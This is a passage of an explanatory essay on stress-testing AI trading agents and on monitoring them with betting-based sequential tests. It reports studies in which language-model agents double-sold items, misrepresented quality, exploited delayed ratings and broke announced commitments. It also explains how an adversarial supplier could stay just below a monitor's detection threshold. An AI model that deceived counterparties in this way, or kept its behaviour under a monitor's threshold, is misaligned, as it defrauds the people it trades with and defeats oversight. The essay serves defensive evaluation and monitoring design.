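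Nobody appears to have published a convincing defense since then. KataGo's training site lists stronger networks from March and April 2026 but no tests against new attackers, and the May 2024 network appears to be the latest that researchers have attacked in this way. In August 2026, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* quoted the Chinese champion Ke Jie as saying that people can still beat the best programs with chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. This agrees with the earlier research, but it is a livestream remark, not a measured win rate.

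A better-known human victory is weaker evidence. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. Shin started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). He won the second game by carefully protecting that lead, which is ordinary strong play, not an exploit.

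### A market where the losers did not notice

Most experiments with trading agents built on language models have been closer to panel tests, because the agents respond to each other but nobody trains one to beat another.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Each person told an AI interviewer what they wanted to trade and received a budget of $100. The agents then negotiated in the company's chat system without human help. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants carried out only the 186 deals from one of the all-Opus markets, which were worth just over $4,000 in total.

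Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller (p = 0.030), and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer (p = 0.015). The average price was about $20, so these gaps were about 13% and 12%. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each.

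Anthropic estimated the price gaps from completed deals, and the agents chose which deals to make. If Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the figures may overstate its advantage in haggling.

The participants didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that chance could easily produce. A company that judges its buying agent by staff satisfaction could therefore miss a loss of this size. To detect it, the company would have to compare the prices that different agents pay for similar items.

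The counterparts adapted to offers and counteroffers within each market, but the four markets ran at the same time, so no agent could apply what it learned in one to another. Anthropic also says it didn't make the market especially adversarial. The experiment supports the modest prediction that an agent will get worse prices when its counterparts switch to stronger models. It doesn't measure how much a supplier could gain by studying the agent for months.

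Tougher instructions did not help much either. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for it didn't pay less.

### Forty-five continuations of a simulated market

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a larger simulation in which agents list second-hand goods, negotiate, ship and rate each other. The simulator records each item's owner and condition, so it can check the agents' claims. It can also save the state of a whole market, which lets testers compare agents from an identical starting point.

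They first ran three markets for 30 simulated days, each with 100 agents using one model. They then copied each market and gave 20 of the agents to one of five tested models, while the other 80 kept the original model. Each copy ran for seven more days under one of three sets of instructions for the 20 tested agents:

- *Ordinary*: meet your buying and selling goals, list only items you own and describe them truthfully.
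- *Deadline*: also complete three sales within five days and two purchases within three.
- *Adversarial*: also get money from others, for example by selling items you don't own.

Three markets, five models and three sets of instructions give 45 continuations.

All five models tried to promise one item to several buyers, even under ordinary instructions. They made 71 such attempts under ordinary instructions and 107 under deadlines. Attempts rose by 51% while agreed deals rose by 32%, so busier trading explains only part of the increase. The simulated platform doesn't reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer. An external check like the one-order rule described earlier would stop these double sales whichever model the seller used.

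The next table shows the share of the tested sellers' agreed deals that the platform recorded as completed even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised.

| Tested model | Ordinary instructions | Adversarial instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
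| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost identical under ordinary instructions but very different under adversarial ones. A company that expects suppliers to give their agents adversarial instructions can't infer how those agents will behave from a test that uses ordinary instructions.

Adversarial instructions raised average weekly earnings from $20 to $33 per tested agent, mostly through sales of items the sellers never had. Wang, Shi and colleagues also recalculated the results assuming that buyers who inspected an item would notice any problem and refuse it. Reliable inspection removed nearly all the profit from cheating in this simulation, with adversarial instructions raising earnings only from $17.65 to $18.18.

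These tests changed the tested agents' instructions but not their counterparts'. They are better evidence of how much harm a model may do to others than of how well it resists a hostile counterpart. The closest evidence on resistance comes from the tested agents' purchases. Under deadlines, 19% of their completed purchases involved a seller who had double-sold, overstated or never owned the item, compared with 14% under ordinary instructions. The effect of deadlines depended on the other agents in the market. The share rose by about 10 percentage points in the markets based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, but not in the one based on GPT-5.5.

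The other 80 agents kept their histories and could rate or report agents that cheated, so they could adapt somewhat. But their underlying models stayed fixed, they had only seven days, and nobody rewarded them for finding the tested agents' weaknesses. Each combination ran only once. The results support predictions about similar populations over a similar period and identify failures that a learning counterpart could try to provoke.

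### Memory without retraining

A counterpart can learn by keeping notes, without new model weights. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), Lei, Nguyen and colleagues gave buyers and sellers a memory of past rounds. Each seller privately chose whether to make a high- or low-quality product and which quality to advertise. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings but discovered the true quality only after paying.

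Suppose a high-quality product sells for 10 and costs 6 to make, while a low-quality one costs 2 to make. An honest seller earns 4 per sale, and a seller that passes off low quality as high earns 8. Bad ratings may eventually drive buyers away, but if ratings appear after a delay of three rounds, a new seller can cheat for three rounds before any complaint shows up. A test shorter than three rounds would end before buyers saw any complaints.

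The researchers also tried a *warrant*, a deposit that the seller loses if a buyer proves that the advertisement was false. With a deposit of 7, the cheating seller in this example keeps only 1. The researchers found that the agents exploited the weaknesses of ratings without being told to, and that warrants reduced the deception.

Both sides could adapt from round to round, which makes this design closer to real repeated trade than a single market run is. However, every agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the experiment shows only how copies of one older model adapt to each other. A test in which every supplier expects to continue would miss changes in behavior before a supplier leaves. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier study of human sellers on eBay, whose negative feedback rose by 44% before they left the site.

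Magentic Marketplace, a 2025 simulator, includes deliberate manipulation. But as Wang, Shi and colleagues describe it, each run covers one transaction and leaves no lasting record, so the results can't show what a counterpart learns over repeated contracts.

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) measures how much an agent can improve by keeping notes, with no change to its language model. Six simulated countries negotiate tariffs and shares of trade, and a simulator calculates the economic effects of the deals they sign. The tested agent records which deals turned out well and keeps a profile of each counterpart's trustworthiness, predictability and willingness to concede.

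Over 20 successive runs, the score of the agent's country rose from 58.2 to 73.2. A version that could not carry notes from one run to the next finished at 65.2, so the notes account for about 8 points of the final score. Only the agent under test was learning, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent performs when its counterpart learns. The score also measures the health of a whole economy, which can improve without harming another country. But a supplier could use the same method, and one that signs a contract every day would have 20 runs to learn from in 20 days.

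### Putting a learning supplier into the test

The company can reverse this design and give the notes to the test supplier. After each practice negotiation, the supplier's agent records the arguments it used, the replies from the company's agent and the final price, and it reads these notes before the next negotiation. A second supplier with the same model and instructions negotiates without notes. If the first supplier gets higher prices over successive negotiations and the second doesn't, the difference in price is what the first gained by learning.

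This is much cheaper than training a model, so it is a sensible first search. A supplier with more resources could also retrain its model on thousands of negotiations with a copy of the agent, and the vendor should test for that separately. The realistic number of attempts depends on the supplier's access to the agent. A supplier that meets the agent only through real contracts gets about 250 attempts in a working year, while one that can buy the same product can make thousands in a day.

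A vendor could then report: "We trained five suppliers to maximize their own profit, with up to 10,000 practice negotiations each. The most successful raised the average price the agent paid by 8%." The company can compare this result with those of other agents tested in the same way, with the same limit on practice negotiations. It can't treat 8% as a maximum, so it still needs an external price limit if a larger loss would be unacceptable.

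Whenever the vendor changes the model or the prompt, it should first rerun the suppliers it has already trained, because this costs little. If the new version loses to them, the vendor should fix it before paying to train new ones. If the new version wins, the vendor still has to train new suppliers against it, since KataGo's defended versions beat the attackers they had seen before but lost to new ones.

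## Watching for a broken assumption during deployment

Once the agent signs real contracts, its operator can check the guarantee against each new result. The operator can't fix the number of observations in advance, because it wants to step in as soon as something goes wrong. If it repeated an ordinary significance test after every contract, it would eventually reject even a claim that is exactly right. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

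### Betting against the claim

*Testing by betting* lets the company check the results as often as it likes. Suppose the vendor claims that before every contract, given everything that has happened so far, the chance of a breach (here, a late delivery) is at most 5%. An imaginary gambler starts with capital of 1 and bets on a breach in every contract. One possible bet multiplies the capital by 4.8 after a breach and by 0.8 otherwise. If the chance of a breach is p, the expected multiplier is 4.8p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 + 4p. This is at most 1 when p is at most 5%, so the gambler can expect to profit only if the claim is false.

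The company raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100. Three breaches in a row at the start are enough, since 4.8³ is about 111. If the claim is true, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most 1%. This follows from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939:

1. Let the gambler stop betting as soon as the capital reaches 100.
2. Every bet has an expected multiplier of at most 1, so after any number of contracts the expected capital is still at most 1.
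3. Let P be the probability that the capital has reached 100 by then. It is at least 100 in those cases and never negative in the others, so the expected capital is at least 100P.
4. Therefore P is at most 1%. The same limit holds for every number of contracts, so it holds for the whole run.

The proof still works if contracts depend on one another or suppliers change their habits. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) describes a version in which the gambler announces each bet and an adversary then chooses the distribution of the next outcome. The false-alarm limit holds as long as the average of each distribution equals the claimed value.

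It does matter that the claim bounds the chance of a breach given the past. The long-run guarantee from updating the buffer after every delivery does not bound that chance, but the company can check the guarantee by counting misses. With a one-day step and a 10% target, at most 131 of 1,000 deliveries can miss. A 132nd miss proves that some delivery was more than 30 days late, that results arrived too slowly for the update, or that the software has a fault.

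The company can also react before the capital reaches 100. Shafer's *Testing by betting* suggests that multiplying the money by 5 might merit attention, while multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. Even if the claim is true, the capital can have up to a 20% chance of reaching 5, so that level suits a response that takes little effort, such as asking an employee to read the latest negotiations.

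### Choosing the bet

The first bet works badly against a supplier that breaches every tenth contract, twice the promised rate. Over ten contracts, the capital shrinks by a factor of 4.8 × 0.8⁹, or about 0.64. A more cautious bet, which multiplies the capital by 1.95 after a breach and 0.95 otherwise, gains 23% every ten contracts. At that rate the capital reaches 100 after about 223 contracts. If the breaches fall on contracts 10, 20, 30 and so on, the alarm comes with the 23rd breach, on contract 230.

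Ramdas and colleagues explain that the capital grows fastest in the long run when each multiplier is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the outcome under the suspected alternative divided by its probability under the claim. For a suspected breach rate q, the multipliers are q/0.05 after a breach and (1 − q)/0.95 otherwise. The first bet is therefore ideal against a breach rate of 24%, and the second against one of about 10%. The most extreme bet multiplies the capital by 20 after a breach and by zero otherwise. They call this "betting the farm", because a single punctual delivery leaves the gambler with nothing to bet on later evidence.

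The company doesn't have to know the breach rate in advance, because it can split the capital between several bets and add up the results. The total still starts at 1 and can't grow in expectation if the claim is true, so the proof applies. The table shows roughly how many contracts each choice needs.

| Supplier's behavior | Multipliers 4.8 and 0.8 | Multipliers 1.95 and 0.95 | Half the capital on each |
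|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches every contract | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Breaches 24% of contracts | 22 | 38 | 25 |
| Breaches 10% of contracts | No alarm | 223 | 257 |

A supplier that knows the bets can still keep its breach rate just below the level they detect. The cautious bet gains only if the breach rate is above about 7.1%. Against a steady 7%, even the ideal bet needs about 1,220 contracts to raise an alarm, which is more than three years at one contract a day. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the promised 5% still holds.

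The bet may also depend on anything the company knows before the delivery. Suppose every tenth order is large, and the supplier breaches half of the large orders and none of the small ones. The overall rate is exactly 5%, so a monitor that treats all orders alike does not detect a problem. A gambler that uses the first bet on large orders and does not bet on small ones reaches 100 after about seven large orders, or 70 contracts.

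*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with a simulated agent that moves left or right in a wind. The model predicts that 75% of moves succeed in either direction, but in fact 95% succeed to the right and 55% to the left. If the agent moves both ways equally often, its overall success rate is still 75%, as the model predicts. The paper also proves that, for a broad class of claims about what can happen next, any monitor with a limited lifetime chance of a false alarm can be matched by a betting monitor with the same limit that raises the alarm at least as early on every possible run.

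### Testing exchangeability itself

Split conformal prediction doesn't guarantee that a buffer has a 90% chance of covering the next delivery given all past records. An unlucky set of records can leave coverage below 90% even when the delays are exchangeable, and a gambler betting against 90% coverage could then get rich even though the suppliers' behavior hasn't changed.

A *conformal martingale* bets against exchangeability directly. For each new delivery, the company calculates a p-value, the share of all delays so far that are longer than the new one, with ties broken at random. If the delays are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use bets that multiply the capital by

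1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, the gambler bets on unusually late deliveries. If a new delivery is the latest of 100, p is below 0.01 and the capital grows by almost half. Twelve record delays in a row raise the alarm at 100.

The gambler has to look only at the p-values, not at the delays themselves. Ramdas and colleagues explain that exchangeability is such a broad hypothesis that a gambler who also saw the delays would have no fair bet that could ever profit.

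Because this test uses ranks, it can raise an alarm before any delivery misses the buffer, for example when typical delays grow from two days to five under a six-day buffer. With bets in both directions, it can also raise an alarm when suppliers become more punctual. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that a monitor should ignore such harmless changes, and they test directly whether the loss has risen by more than a tolerated amount.

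*WATCH* runs two tests. One checks only the inputs to the predictions, such as the mix of domestic and overseas orders, and the other also checks the outcomes. When the mix changes mildly, the method reweights the old records and continues. If the second test raises an alarm and the first doesn't, the same kinds of order now have different delays, which narrows the search for the cause but doesn't identify it.

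### Changes that come late

Counterparts built on language models can change their behavior within a few rounds. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten-round games, announcing their moves before acting. In a game where everyone loses unless one player pays, GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements in the first round and at least a third by the fifth. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Claude Opus 4.6 broke 100% of its announcements in the first round but 6% in the second.

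A gambler who has bet against the assumption throughout a long good period has almost no money left when the assumption breaks. After 1,000 punctual deliveries, the first bet would need 146 breaches in a row for its wealth to reach 100. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that standard conformal martingales have the same weakness, since their delay in detecting a change can grow in proportion to the length of the good period.

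The remedy is to divide the starting capital among many gamblers, each of whom starts betting at a different contract. Suppose the gambler who starts at contract s gets a share of 1/(s(s + 1)). These shares add up to 1, so the false-alarm limit is unchanged. The gambler who starts at contract 1,001 gets only about a millionth of the capital but loses none of it on the first 1,000 contracts. After 12 breaches, that gambler's capital alone reaches 100.

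In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) use a similar division with larger shares for late starters. They tested it on the uncertainty scores of an image classifier whose inputs were suddenly corrupted. With 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the corruption, the median detection delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier method. The delay still grows with the logarithm of the length of the good period, and they prove that no monitor with a lifetime limit on false alarms can avoid this growth.

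A company can avoid this growth by accepting that a false alarm will come eventually. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also give a detector that guarantees a minimum average time until a false alarm. If that average is at least 10,000 contracts, the chance of a false alarm in the first 365 is at most 3.65%. This detector is a reasonable choice if an alarm only triggers a review, but the company will probably prefer the lifetime limit if an alarm ends the contract with a supplier.

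Late changes cause another problem for ranks. If new delays are added to the records used for comparison, late deliveries soon look normal. Liu and colleagues therefore compare every new score with a fixed set of old ones and make the bets more conservative to allow for errors in that set. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) also keeps the set fixed, but proves that its size limits the power of any test that works for every distribution, so waiting longer can't fully make up for having only 99 records.

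### An agent that supplies its own evidence

An agent that keeps adjusting its buffer can mask a change from its own monitor. If suppliers slow down and the agent lengthens the buffer to match, the miss rate may barely change. The company can still see the change if it also scores each delivery against the original six-day rule.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, found this effect in forecasting systems that learn during use. The adjusted forecasts adapted to a lasting change within one forecast period, while the original frozen model's errors stayed high. The paper also found that reusing outcomes can cause false alarms. Each forecast covered 96 future steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 outcomes. In a simulation where nothing had changed, this overlap raised false alarms from 2 or 3 in 60 runs to 58 or 59. A company that monitors a moving average of delays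 would make the same mistake, and should instead count each delivery once.

### What to do at an alarm

An alarm is strong evidence that the claim has failed, but the company may not know why for weeks. It has to decide before deployment what the agent will do in the meantime, and ordinary code outside the model should switch the agent to that behavior. The monitor in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) can pause the agent, roll back its actions or escalate the problem. Rolling back does little once a supplier has signed and been paid. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends a rapid return to the previous version when a new one fails in a limited release, which helps if the new version caused the problem. It may not help if suppliers have learned to exploit the agent, because they may know the previous version even better.

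A *fallback policy* must have a guarantee that doesn't depend on the assumption that failed. If exchangeability has failed, the agent can use a 30-day buffer, provided no delivery can be later than that, or the strategy that guarantees the security value. Another buffer calculated from the same 99 records wouldn't work, because its guarantee also depends on exchangeability. If a supplier may never deliver, the agent should stop buying from it.

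Once suppliers have adjusted to the fallback, the company can recalibrate on fresh records. The new claim gets a new gambler with a capital of 1, but the false-alarm probabilities add up across claims. With the alarm set at 100 for each of ten successive claims, the probability of at least one false alarm is at most 10%. Raising the threshold to 200 for the first claim, 400 for the second, 800 for the third and so on keeps the total below 1%.

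A supplier may want to set off the alarm, just as it may want to distort a recalibration. If the fallback in the buffer game is to switch from a six-day to a ten-day buffer, the supplier can deliver late three times at the start, lose 6 points, and earn them back over the next six contracts. The company should choose a fallback that the supplier likes less than the normal policy, such as moving its orders to a competitor.

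The response to a broken assumption also needs testing. In Han and colleagues' experiments, some automatic responses intervened too often on clean data, and others failed when the corruption lasted.

### The loss before an alarm

Ville's inequality limits false alarms but doesn't promise a quick alarm when the claim is false. The gambler's arithmetic does limit the damage, however. With multipliers of 1.95 and 0.95, the capital after t contracts with b breaches is 1.95^b × 0.95^(t − b). It stays below 100 only while

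b < 6.4 + 0.0713t.

In a run of 1,000 contracts, the alarm goes off at the 78th breach at the latest, so the company suffers at most 78 breaches before it stops. If it never risks more than 500 euros on a contract, it loses at most 39,000 euros from breaches, whatever the suppliers do. Even if the claim were true, the expected loss from breaches could be as high as 25,000 euros.

This assumes the company learns each result before signing the next contract. If results arrive 30 contracts late, another 30 contracts are open when the alarm sounds, which could add as much as 15,000 euros to the loss. Limiting the total value of open contracts to 5,000 euros reduces this addition to at most that amount. The limit also helps when many suppliers run the same software and fail on the same day.

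Stopping a bad negotiation before the agent signs prevents the loss. *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential testing within a single agent run. Another model scores the agent's steps, and the test uses those scores to predict whether the run will succeed, while limiting how often it flags a run that would have succeeded.

### One large betrayal

Suppose a supplier delivers 200 orders of 50 euros on time, then takes 20,000 euros in advance for a large order and delivers nothing. It has breached only 0.5% of its contracts, too few to trigger an alarm. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) lists this among the known tricks of online sellers, along with cheating just before leaving a market and returning under a new account. The fraud may not show up in ratings either. In the simulated markets of Lei and colleagues, each purchase adds one thumbs-up or thumbs-down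 to the seller's record, regardless of its price.

A better bet wouldn't help, because a supplier that keeps the promise may still have a 5% chance of a breach on the large order. A monitor that raised an alarm after that one breach would have up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, which is more than the 1% allowed. So no monitor that stays within its limit can raise an alarm after a single breach following a clean record, and by then the money is already lost.

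The company therefore has to limit what a single breach can cost. Suppose the supplier's profit margin is 10% and the company never buys from it again after a betrayal. By keeping the 20,000 euros, the supplier earns 18,000 more than it would by delivering, which equals its profit on 3,600 ordinary orders. With a cap of 500 euros, the advantage falls to 450 euros, or the profit on 90 ordinary orders. A supplier that expects more than 90 further orders of that size earns more by staying honest. One that is about to close has no future orders to lose, so the company should set the cap at an amount it can afford to lose.

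The cap can also grow with the supplier's record. Suppose the company makes a profit of 10 euros on each order, has one order open at a time, and risks at most 50 euros plus its total profit from that supplier so far. After 200 good orders, the limit is 2,050 euros. If the supplier cheats, the company can lose all its profit from that supplier plus at most 50 euros. A cheat that returns under 100 new names can still take 5,000 euros, unless the company pays new suppliers only on delivery.
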